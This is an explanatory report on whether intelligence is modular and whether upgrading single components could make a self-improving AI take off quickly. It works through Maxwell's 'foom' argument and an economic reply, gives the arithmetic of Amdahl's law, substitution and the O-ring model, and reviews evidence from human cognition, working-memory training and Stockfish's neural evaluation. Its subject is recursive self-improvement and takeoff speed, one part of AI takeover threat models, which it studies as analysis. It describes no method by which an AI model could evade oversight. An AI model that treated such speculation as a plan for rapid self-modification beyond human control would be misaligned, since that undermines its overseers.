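# Is Intelligence Modular, and Can Upgrading Single Components Speed Up a General AI System?

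## The argument, the reply and the arithmetic behind them

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. People have disagreed for decades about how fast this process would run. Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the usual terms "soft takeoff" for a system improving itself over years or decades and "hard takeoff" for one doing so over minutes, days or months. The slang word for a hard takeoff is "foom".

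The answer depends partly on how an intelligent system is structured. A component is any part that engineers can change on its own. A module is a component that does a distinct job and exchanges only limited information with the rest of the system. If intelligence comes from one general procedure, a better procedure improves everything at once. If it comes from dozens of modules, somebody has to improve each one, and the slowest or weakest may hold back the rest.

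The best-known debate on the speed of takeoff took place in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was plausible. Hanson expected progress to come from many small insights, with few big ones left to find. The argument about modules came from a reader of the debate who at first agreed more with Yudkowsky and later more with Hanson.

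### From a programmer's day to a machine's mind

John Maxwell's *Why AI may not foom* (2013), posted on LessWrong on 24 March, argued that a self-improving AGI might get better along a fairly smooth curve. Maxwell began with Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who hoped to make his team more productive by having it improve its own software tools. Yudkowsky had called this plan "insufficiently recursive" in 2008. Maxwell agreed and tried to explain why.

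A programmer who improves a piece of software has to choose a feature, recall how the relevant code works, think of ways to add the feature, compare them, write the code, test it, trace the cause of each bug and work out a fix. Each of these tasks involves smaller ones, such as reading code, typing and thinking. If the programmer spends 5% of the working day looking through code and builds a tool that cuts this time to zero, the other 95% of the work still takes as long as before, so the programmer becomes only about 5% faster.

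Maxwell then applied the same reasoning to a mind. If intelligence is a complicated process that spreads its computation fairly evenly over many different modules, upgrading one module does little for the whole. To make the whole system faster by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), "almost all of your AGI's components will need to be improved radically". A few components that resist improvement are enough to prevent a speedup that large. On this view, an AI that rewrites its own code is in the programmer's position, and each clever rewrite makes it a few percent faster.

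Maxwell drew evidence from the history of technology. Maxwell thought one apparent counterexample, Moore's law (the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), was an outlier, and guessed that shrinking a transistor does not require improving dozens of different parts. Maxwell added that research budgets in the semiconductor industry had also grown greatly, and that whole computers tend to have other bottlenecks. Databases seemed to owe most of their gains to faster chips. The main example was compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. According to Maxwell, all the compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 had made typical programs run only 3.3 times faster if they worked mostly with whole numbers, and 8.1 times faster if they did mostly scientific arithmetic.

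### What the compiler figures measure

Those two numbers come from *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), a short technical report from the University of Virginia. Proebsting's law, named after the computer scientist Todd Proebsting, is a half-serious counterpart to Moore's law. It holds that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott tested it on a single workstation with a standard set of benchmark programs. He measured each program's speed with compiler optimizations switched off and compared it with the best speed the manufacturer had reported. The best speed was on average 3.3 times the unoptimized speed for the eight whole-number programs and 8.1 times for the nine scientific ones, where individual ratios ran from 3.5 to over 17.

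Scott's experiment therefore used no old compiler. For the whole-number programs, it compared a modern compiler with a deliberately handicapped version of the same compiler. That version still used some techniques that the earliest compilers lacked, so the ratio of 3.3 may understate the progress a little. For the scientific programs, Scott made the unoptimized runs with a different compiler, GNU Fortran 77, and compared them with the manufacturer's figures, so part of the ratio of 8.1 may reflect differences between the two compilers. Scott also counted compiler research from 1955, which spreads the gain over 45 years rather than the roughly 30 that Maxwell assumed. This lowers the yearly gain to under 3% for whole-number programs and a little under 5% for scientific ones, compared with about 60% from hardware.

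A later informal test did use an old compiler. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares its title with Scott's report, compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 on a library of graphics routines. The law predicted a speedup of about 1.5 times over that span. Most routines ran 10 to 20% faster when compiled with the newer version, but a couple ran slower. The newer version also took twice as long to compile the code. The author spent one evening on the test and warned that the routines were already highly tuned, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

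Compiler progress really is slow, but that may not support the argument about modules, as Maxwell partly conceded. A compiler is hard to improve because it must handle a huge variety of programs, whereas the argument about AI concerns the variety of parts inside one system.

The compiler example also shows nearly the opposite of what it was meant to illustrate, a problem the post does not raise. A program's speed is roughly the product of the processor's speed and the quality of the compiled code. In Scott's own illustration, a program would run about 2.5 times slower if a 25-year-old compiler had produced it, and almost 80,000 times slower on a 25-year-old computer. Compilers barely improved for decades, but computing as a whole still became tens of thousands of times faster, because processors improved and the slow progress in compilers did not cancel that gain.

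A reader commenting on *Why AI may not foom* raised a different objection. Recompiling an old Fortran program might make it eight times faster, but a modern program for the same scientific problem, with better algorithms, is more likely to be a thousand times faster. The commenter relied on a graph about magnetohydrodynamics, the study of fluids that conduct electricity, in the second volume of *A Science-based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report by researchers who run such simulations. A gain of that size is believable, because Berkeley Lab reported a 30-fold improvement in the same field from one new method, which refines a simulation's grid selectively, compared with a uniform grid at the highest resolution. An AGI could presumably change its algorithms as well as its compiler, and if so, better compilation would account for only the smaller part of the improvement it could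 make to its own software.

Another commenter answered that software gains must run out. For any task on a given machine, there is a fastest possible program, and a program 25% as efficient can double its efficiency only twice. This is true, but we don't know how much room for improvement that leaves without knowing how far the first AGI will be from the limit. The defender of algorithms expected it to be far away, since people seldom find the best method for a hard problem on the first try.

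### The reply from economics

This report takes its subject from a reply in the same comment thread. The commenter pointed out that an economy is also a complicated mixture of different parts, "yet it has improved by orders of magnitude". If Maxwell's reasoning held for every system with many different parts, economies should have stalled as soon as some industry failed to keep up.

The commenter gave two reasons why they did not. First, when a material becomes scarce enough to hold back production, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less, find a new way of making it or switch to something else. Second, progress elsewhere frees resources. A society that has radically improved every process except one has far more tools, money and people to devote to the remaining one than it had at the start. It can also do without that process, as when mineral oil replaced whale oil.

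The reply is sound as a general objection, since it shows that having many different parts does not by itself prevent enormous growth. But Maxwell's thesis was about pace, and the economy grew over decades and centuries. People have to discover and then build workarounds, and the reply includes no estimate of how long an AI would need to find one inside itself. The reply also depends on a substitute existing, which is not guaranteed for any particular part of a mind, just as it was not guaranteed for lamp fuel before somebody found one.

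Bottlenecks may be easier to find in the AI than in the economy. Prices are a slow and noisy signal of scarcity, whereas a programmer can use an ordinary diagnostic tool to find within minutes which routine takes the most time. If an AI's modules resemble routines in this way, its bottleneck is easy to find but hard to widen.

### Three claims inside the argument

Maxwell's conclusion needs three separate things to be true, and the post states them almost in one breath.

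The argument depends on intelligence having modules. If every task relies mostly on one general mechanism, improving that mechanism helps with all of them. Maxwell's own post hints at this. In a passage on why humans are cleverer than other apes, Maxwell suggests that intelligence might be something like a product of processing speed, brain volume, neuron density and several other factors, including learned mental methods. Doubling any one factor in a product doubles the result. The passage does not contradict the argument about modules, because a factor such as processing speed makes every module faster. But it does show that a system can be full of modules and still have components whose improvement improves the whole system.

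The argument also depends on the computation being spread evenly across modules. If an AI had fifty modules but spent 90% of its time in one of them, making that module extremely fast would speed up the whole system almost tenfold.

Finally, the argument depends on modules being unable to replace one another. People who cannot picture a rotated shape can sometimes work out the answer in words. If an AI can similarly reroute a task from a weak module to a strong one, the weak module limits it only to the extent that the detour uses extra resources. The economic reply disputes only this third claim.

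These claims are independent. A mind might be highly modular with very uneven loads, or have even loads among parts that substitute freely. How much these claims matter depends on how the parts combine to produce the result. The parts can combine in several ways, each with its own arithmetic.

### When times add: Amdahl's law

The programmer's day is a case of Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part takes a share p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times faster, the whole becomes faster by the factor

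speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time that is unchanged, and p/s is the time the improved part now takes. However large s becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If p is 5%, the limit is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

Take an AI with 20 modules that work one after another, each using 5% of the time. Under the formula, extended to several parts, improvements have these effects:

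| Change | Time remaining, out of 100 | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| One module infinitely fast | 95 | 1.05 times |
| Ten modules 100 times faster | 50.5 | 2 times |
| Nineteen modules 100 times faster | 5.95 | 17 times |
| Nineteen modules 100 times faster, the last one twice as fast | 3.45 | 29 times |
| All twenty modules 100 times faster | 1 | 100 times |

The arithmetic supports Maxwell's claim. Making half the modules a hundred times faster only doubles the system's speed. If just one module out of twenty stays at its original speed, a potential hundredfold gain falls to seventeenfold.

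But the same table also contains an answer to Maxwell. After the nineteen improvements, the last module takes 5 of the 5.95 units of time, or 84% of the total. Doubling its speed now raises the speed of the whole system from 17 to 29 times the original, a gain of 72%. At the start, the same improvement would have gained less than 3%. The gain from speeding up a bottleneck grows as everything else gets faster, which is the commenter's incentive with time in place of price. It does not follow that anyone can fix the module, because the formula doesn't measure how hard that would be.

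The arithmetic assumes that the shares of time are known and even, and that the modules take turns. If all twenty run side by side and the system has to wait for the last one to finish, the total time is that of the slowest module, not the sum of all twenty. Speeding up nineteen equal modules then gains nothing until the twentieth improves too. A faster processor that all the modules share avoids this problem because it speeds up every module at once.

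### When one input can replace another: the constant-elasticity formula

Amdahl's law has no room for substitution. The programmer who is slow at testing must still test. Economists use a more general formula for cases where a producer can use more of one input and less of another:

output = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here each x is the amount of an input, such as labour or machinery, each a is that input's weight, and ρ (rho) governs how easily one input replaces another. The weights add up to 1. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If an input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, producers reduce its use relative to the other by σ percent.

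When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Buyers cannot cut back much on the scarce input as its price rises, so its share of total spending grows, and a fixed supply of it limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. When σ is exactly 1, spending shares stay constant and output has no upper limit, but each increase in the plentiful input adds less than the one before. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. The scarce input's share of spending shrinks, and the producer could in principle do without it.

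Amdahl's law turns out to be one case of this formula. If ρ is −1, and so σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 divided by a sum of shares over speeds, which is exactly the speedup calculation. In other words, Maxwell's programmer lives in a world where σ is 0.5. That makes it possible to run the example of the 20 equal modules again and ask what happens if the parts can replace each other more easily:

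| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | One of 20 parts improved 100 times | Nineteen of 20 parts improved 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.05 times | 17 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 79 times |
| 2 | 2.1 times | 91 times |

The right-hand column supports the economic reply, since with even moderate substitution, one laggard among twenty parts does little harm. The left-hand column gives Maxwell more support. Improving a single part a hundredfold never transforms the whole, and it at least doubles the output only when the parts are good substitutes. Each side is therefore partly right, Maxwell about the first upgrade and the commenter about the last obstacle.

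The ceiling on output is very sensitive to σ just below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers two inputs with equal weights, one fixed and the other growing without limit. With σ at 0.5, output can at most double. At about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, it can rise about sixfold. At about 0.83 it can rise 32-fold, and at 1 the limit disappears. Estimates of σ are rough, and a small error can change the predicted bottleneck from severe to mild.

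The value of σ also depends on how long one waits. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers but the same machines, the workers get in each other's way. Given time, the owners reorganize production to suit the new mix. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that this is why labour and capital look like complements over a year or two but have an elasticity near 1 in the long run. This fits the reply about economies, since finding a workaround means reorganizing, but reorganizing takes time, which the reply left out. An AI that thinks quickly might reorganize its own work in days, though this is conjecture.

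Economists have mostly estimated σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Nobody has tested whether the formula still holds when one input grows a hundredfold or a millionfold, and σ may well change as it does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which people do some steps and AI does others, with neighbouring AI steps joined into unbroken chains. In this model, production as a whole can still take a constant-elasticity form, which gives some support for using the formula for work that consists of many steps. The gains from better AI are non-linear, however, so a small improvement in its quality need not bring a proportionally small gain in output.

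### When reliabilities multiply: the O-ring model

A system with many parts can fall short in speed or quantity, but often the problem is the quality of the result. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold, though thousands of other parts had worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model after the O-ring. In his model, the quality of a finished good equals the qualities of all the tasks that went into it, multiplied together. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

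Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36%. If engineers make one step perfect, the chance rises to 38%. If they raise every step to 99%, it rises to 82%. This supports the view that a system has to improve broadly. Longer tasks require even greater reliability, since a hundred steps at 99% all succeed only 37% of the time.

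In one way, however, the O-ring model is less severe than Amdahl's law. If nineteen steps are perfect and the last works 95% of the time, the whole succeeds 95% of the time, so a single lagging step adds no failures beyond its own. A step that fails often does much more damage. If it works one time in ten, the whole succeeds at most 10% of the time, however good the other steps are, because none of them can be more than 100% reliable.

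Improving one part also raises the value of improving the others. Perfecting one step adds 2 percentage points when the others are at 95%, and 5 points when the others are already perfect. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use this property to model work. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others, and a firm may have to adopt several machines together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the average exposure of a job's tasks to automation is the wrong measure, and that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more.

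Their example of the worker illustrates the economic reply on a small scale. Progress in one place frees time for the weak spot, without anybody having to invent a substitute. An AI that could move computing power from a module that has become efficient to one that is still unreliable would benefit in the same way, provided the unreliable module improves with more computing power, which some modules won't.

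### Faster and more capable

Maxwell writes that upgrading a module does little for the system's performance, and a sentence or two later that it does little for the system's thinking speed. These claims need to be kept separate, because better performance could mean solving harder problems, while faster thinking means only reaching the same answers sooner.

In a long argument in the comments on *Why AI may not foom*, one participant asked whether hardware that runs twice as fast would not simply solve a problem twice as fast. The reply was that it would, but it would not be twice as smart, and that a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would still be a chicken's brain. Another participant gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If a method's work doubles with every added city, a computer twice as fast can handle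 only 1,001 cities in the time it used to need for 1,000, so doubling the speed barely increases capability. A commenter also pointed out that an approximate method that settles for a good route may do far better, which is another reason why changing the algorithm can matter more than speeding up the old one.

Exponential resource requirements like these are common enough to have led to a rule of thumb. The essay *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* proposes that each doubling of computing resources tends to increase capability by the same amount. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another about two decades later. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt much the same, because each had doubled the machine's memory. If the rule holds, a hundredfold speedup amounts to between six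 and seven equal steps in capability, and how much that matters depends on the size of a step.

Speed is still useful in ways that the chicken brain example does not show. A commenter compared one clever person who has 100 days for a problem with 100 clever people who have one day each, and judged that the single person would usually do better because most problems do not split neatly. A human-level AI running 100 times faster would resemble that single person, since it would have no one to coordinate. It would still be unable to solve problems beyond a person of its ability. Another participant observed that when the work depends on experiments that take a week to run, faster thought only shortens the gaps between experiments.

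## The human mind: separate abilities and the attempt to train one of them

Maxwell's argument assumes that intelligence consists of modules. When Maxwell wrote, the human mind was the only general intelligence available for study, and philosophers and psychologists had been arguing for thirty years about whether it is modular. Psychologists had also tried to strengthen a single mental ability to see whether others improved, which is the closest anyone has come to upgrading one component of a mind.

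### Two ideas of a mental module

The modern debate began with a 1983 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, *The Modularity of Mind*, which lists nine features of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an entry named after the book, explains them in roughly these terms:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences |
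| Mandatory operation | It starts whenever its input arrives, whether the person likes it or not |
| Limited central accessibility | The person is aware of its result but not of the steps that led there |
| Fast processing | It finishes in about half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple ("dog", "chair") and take little computation |
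| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can disable it and leave other abilities intact |
| Characteristic development | It appears on much the same timetable in every child |

Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, and he considers encapsulation the most important. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently cannot use what the viewer knows. Improving an encapsulated module should leave the others undisturbed, but the module also gains nothing from what the rest of the mind learns.

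Fodor thought that perception and language work this way but that reasoning does not. In science, he argued, any fact may turn out to bear on any question, so botany could in principle help settle a dispute in astronomy. Scientists also judge a hypothesis by how simple it is and how well it fits with everything else they believe, which depends on their whole body of beliefs. An encapsulated system can consult only its own store of information, so it could not reason in either of these ways. If people form ordinary beliefs the way scientists form theories, the system that forms them cannot be encapsulated, so by Fodor's definition it is not a module.

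Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that the mind is modular throughout, a view called massive modularity, and compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife. They argue that specialized mechanisms would have solved our ancestors' recurring problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, faster and more reliably than a general one. Their best-known evidence is a card puzzle, the Wason selection task. Most people fail when they have to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule of the same form says that only adults may drink beer and they have to look for people breaking it. A specialized mechanism for catching cheats may explain the difference. Fodor objected that the puzzles differ in more than their subject, because in one people test whether a rule is true and in the other they look for who is breaking it.

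The philosopher Peter Carruthers added an argument that bears on whether AI can be improved one component at a time. He argued that natural selection can improve complex organisms gradually only if their parts can change separately, so an evolved mind probably consists of such parts. Critics reply that the parts of organisms often can't change separately. For example, evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs alone, because lungs come in pairs for the same developmental reasons that the body has a left and a right side. Brain areas also seem unable to grow independently of one another. And a few general mechanisms with a library of specialized programs might do everything that a mind made of many specialized parts can do.

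The two camps also mean different things by "module". Carruthers drops the requirement of encapsulation, and Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define a module by functional specialization, so anything with a particular job can qualify. Reasoning could therefore be modular in their sense but not in Fodor's. Maxwell's arithmetic requires only the weaker sense, because a part with a particular job can slow down the rest whether or not it is encapsulated. But specialized parts that share information freely may also be able to substitute for one another, and the economic reply relies on such substitution.

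### Brain injuries, test scores and brain networks

Brain injuries provide the most vivid evidence that the mind has separate parts. Some patients lose the ability to recognize faces (prosopagnosia) or to see colour (achromatopsia) or movement (akinetopsia), and others can no longer handle complex grammar. Doctors have found each of these deficits in people whose other mental abilities were normal, so each lost ability must depend on something the other abilities don't need.

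These cases mostly concern perception and language, though, where Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists agree that there are modules. A selective deficit also does not prove that a brain region has only one job. As the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has argued, most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many kinds of task. The fusiform face area, named for its response to faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long known as a centre for producing speech, also helps people recognize actions and put them in order.

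Intelligence tests provide evidence for a more general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as memory or spatial puzzles. Psychologists summarize this pattern as a general factor, or *g*, and AI models have one too. In people, it typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores across a set of tests (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, 2026). Particular abilities and measurement error account for the rest.

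Buchanan and colleagues looked for the physical basis of *g* in brain scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. They divided each brain into 85 regions and mapped 818 connections between them. Depending on how they measured the connections, 73 to 85% of the regions and 40 to 53% of the connections were related to *g*, and these lay in every lobe.

The individual effects were tiny. The researchers combined all 818 connections into a single score and tried it on 18,642 people they had held back for testing. Its correlation with general ability was 0.26 at best, so it explained at most 7% of the differences between people. Brain size accounts for part of even that, because larger brains have more fibres to count. When the researchers corrected the fibre counts for the size of each region, the average association fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

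It is less clear which property of the network matters. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), which used scans of 831 young adults, links general intelligence to several networks, to weak long-range connections and to a "small-world" layout, in which a few long links join tight local clusters. M. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness, in 5,937 children and 847 adults. Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that none of the nine predicted general ability, although measures of how individual regions connect to their neighbours did. Both teams took their adults from the Human Connectome Project, so the disagreement probably comes from their methods. The Michigan team used only resting brain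 activity, while the other team also used the brain's physical wiring.

Neither team traced intelligence to a single region. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* (2025) suggests how specialized parts and a general ability might fit together. In people with higher scores, certain frontal and parietal regions connected to a wider variety of the brain's modules, which are tightly connected groups of regions. The overall amount of connection made no significant difference. A brain can evidently contain modules and still depend on communication between them when it reasons.

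### Why a general factor does not prove a single mechanism

The pattern of scores described by *g* could come from a single general mental ability that is stronger in some people than in others, in which case improving that ability would improve performance on everything. But at least two other models can produce the same pattern without such an ability.

In the mutualism model, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from books, for example, and that knowledge makes some problems easier to reason about. In a simple version of the model, each ability ends up at the level

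xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (the sum of the other abilities)

Here xᵢ is the final level of one ability, Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and m is the strength of the help. Suppose there are ten abilities whose K values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and m is 0.063. Any two abilities then correlate at about 0.33, and a general factor accounts for 40% of the variation, as it does in real test scores, even though the model contains no general ability. Raising the K of one ability by 10 points raises that ability's final level by 10.8 points and each of the other nine by 1.4 points. If the mind works like this, upgrading one component helps the others a little, once the gain has had time to spread during development.

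Process-overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains *g* by the mental processes that different tests share. Every mental test requires both specialized processes and general ones, chiefly those that control attention. A person who controls attention poorly will do badly on many different tests, however good their specialized processes are. On this theory, the control of attention is a bottleneck, and improving it should help with almost everything.

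An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) fits this theory. Sixty students took a difficult reasoning test while doing a second task. Producing random numbers, which occupies the control of attention, lowered their scores and accounted for 15% of the variation in them. Tasks that occupied only the short-term storage of sounds or images had no such effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment with tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, the second tasks accounted for 40% of the variation. Working memory therefore seems to limit reasoning, but other things must limit it too.

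The students got worse because something weakened one component. Strengthening that component might not make them better, because another part may already be limiting their performance.

### Training working memory

Working memory was still a promising part to upgrade because it correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Hagemann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that estimated the correlation at 0.72 after allowing for measurement error.

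*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported the first striking success. Participants practised a game called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. The player watches squares appear in different places on a screen while listening to a series of letters, and has to notice whenever a position or a letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. As the player gets better, the program increases the number of steps. People who trained improved more on a test of fluid intelligence than those who didn't, and people who trained for more days gained more.

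This was weaker evidence than it first seemed that upgrading one component had improved the whole. The comparison groups had done no training of any kind, so the trained groups may have done better partly because they expected to or tried harder. The trained groups had also improved on only one of two tests of working memory.

Later researchers gave their comparison groups something to practise. Hagemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Chooi and Thompson (2012) in which people who trained for 20 days became 44% better at the game but no better at reasoning. In an experiment by Redick and colleagues (2013), the comparison group practised searching for shapes on a screen. The people who trained their working memory got slightly worse on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence.

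Three meta-analyses show the wider pattern. Schwaighofer, Fischer and Bühner (2015) covered 65 comparisons from 47 studies. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) covered 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, with 99 samples for memory tests and 119 for more distant skills. The table gives the gains in standard deviations. One standard deviation equals 15 points on an IQ test.

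| Meta-analysis | Trained or nearly identical tasks | Other memory tests | Reasoning and other distant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwaighofer and colleagues | – | 0.37 to 0.72 | 0.14 to 0.16, gone at follow-up |
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | under 0.1 on average |
| Sala and colleagues | – | 0.30, or 0.19 after corrections | zero after corrections |

The corrections account for placebo effects, by counting only studies whose comparison groups also did something demanding, and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Sala and colleagues then added studies of video games, music lessons, chess and games that combine mental and physical exercise, bringing the total to 233 samples. The corrected effect on distant skills was again zero. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that children's gains on a memory test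 were proportional to its similarity to the trained task.

Melby-Lervåg and colleagues did find a small gain in reasoning among adults, 0.10 over comparison groups that had done other training. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives reasons to doubt this figure. The five largest effects behind it came from groups of fewer than 20 people, and in four of the five, the comparison group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. There is no obvious reason for the comparison groups to decline, so chance is a more likely explanation than training.

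### Whether the training improved working memory at all

The training may never have upgraded working memory, so the small change in overall ability is weaker support for Maxwell than it first appears. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), young adults who did 20 sessions of the dual n-back became much better at it and stayed better for at least six months, but they did no better on other tests of working memory, so they had apparently learned only the game itself. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in reasoning, which would be odd if the training had widened a real bottleneck.

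Even a real improvement of this size would be hard to detect. If working memory rose by 0.19 standard deviations, as in the corrected figure, and its entire correlation of 0.72 with fluid intelligence were causal, reasoning would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, or two IQ points. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. By the same reasoning, it would need about 800 per group to detect an effect of 0.14, and the typical group had about 20. No single study could have settled the question, although a real effect of 0.14 should have been somewhat visible in the pooled results.

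The studies show that about ten hours of practice at one memory task does not make people better at reasoning. Nobody has tested what would happen if a person's working memory really doubled.

### Schooling

School takes up far more of a person's time than any training programme, and it does raise test scores. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. To separate this effect from the tendency of cleverer children to stay at school longer, they used studies that took account of earlier test scores or relied on natural experiments, such as laws that made pupils stay on. The gains appeared in every broad kind of ability and lasted through life.

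Higher test scores do not necessarily mean a higher general factor, *g*. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 2015 with data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores alone would predict. A statistical model in which education directly improved particular skills fitted the data better than one in which it worked through *g*.

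The finding comes from a single group of people, all born in the same year. The distinction may also matter little in practice, because pupils benefit about as much from a school that improves many skills separately as from one that improves something the skills share. If the finding holds more widely, education works by improving many components over many years, which is how Maxwell expected an AI to progress.

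Teachers and trainers can change a brain only through experience. They cannot find the part that limits a pupil's reasoning and replace it with a better one. Programmers can do this with software, so the evidence from people may understate what replacing a single component could do for an AI.

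## Chess and Go programs: what replacing one component did

Programmers can replace one component of a chess or Go program, leave the rest unchanged, and have the old and new versions play each other thousands of times.

### Search, evaluation and the Elo scale

A game program has two main modules. The search module works through possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on. The evaluation module gives each position at the end of such a line a number for how good it is. A program needs both because there are too many lines to search to the end of the game, so it has to stop long before then and evaluate the positions it has reached. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game for Go.

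Most strong chess programs use alpha-beta search. It works backwards from the evaluated positions, assuming each player will choose their best move, and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. For example, if one reply refutes a move, the program does not need to examine the other replies. The evaluation module's scores therefore also determine which lines the search module examines next.

Programmers measure playing strength in Elo points, a scale that comes from human chess. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

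expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 230 points gives 79% and 400 points gives 91%. Only differences have a meaning on this scale, so a program rated 3,000 is not twice as strong as one rated 1,500.

### A new evaluation for Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. It used to evaluate positions with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts, such as king safety. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could do the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that they had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions, each based on a search of moderate depth. The network thus learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network".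 A typical move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only the affected part of the network.

The developers tested the two evaluations against each other in 60,000 very fast games. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games with more computing power, the lead was 89 points.

The network won these games although it was slower. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version examined about 50 million positions per second, half as many as the old one. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, includes a 2023 test in which the developers switched off the partial updating of the network, making the program 46% slower and about 68 points weaker. If halving the speed weakened the program by a similar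 amount in 2020, the network's better evaluations added roughly 160 points at equal speed. This estimate is crude because the tests used different versions and playing conditions.

Copeland calculated that Stockfish had improved as much in under a month as it normally did in about two years. That month does not include the work of the people who had invented the method for shogi, or Japanese chess. The gain also varies with the test. In a 600-game tournament that Chess.com held in 2020, the new version, the old one and a rival program finished almost level. But in a later tournament of very fast games, version 12, the first release with the network, was 174 to 217 points ahead of version 11 by Stockfish's measurements, depending on the opening positions. The previous four releases together had gained 207 to 242 points.

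### What else had to change

The developers could replace the old evaluation formula with a network without rewriting the search, because both take in a position and return a number. They still had to change their testing system to handle networks, and according to the Stockfish 12 release notes, the jump in strength came partly from "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

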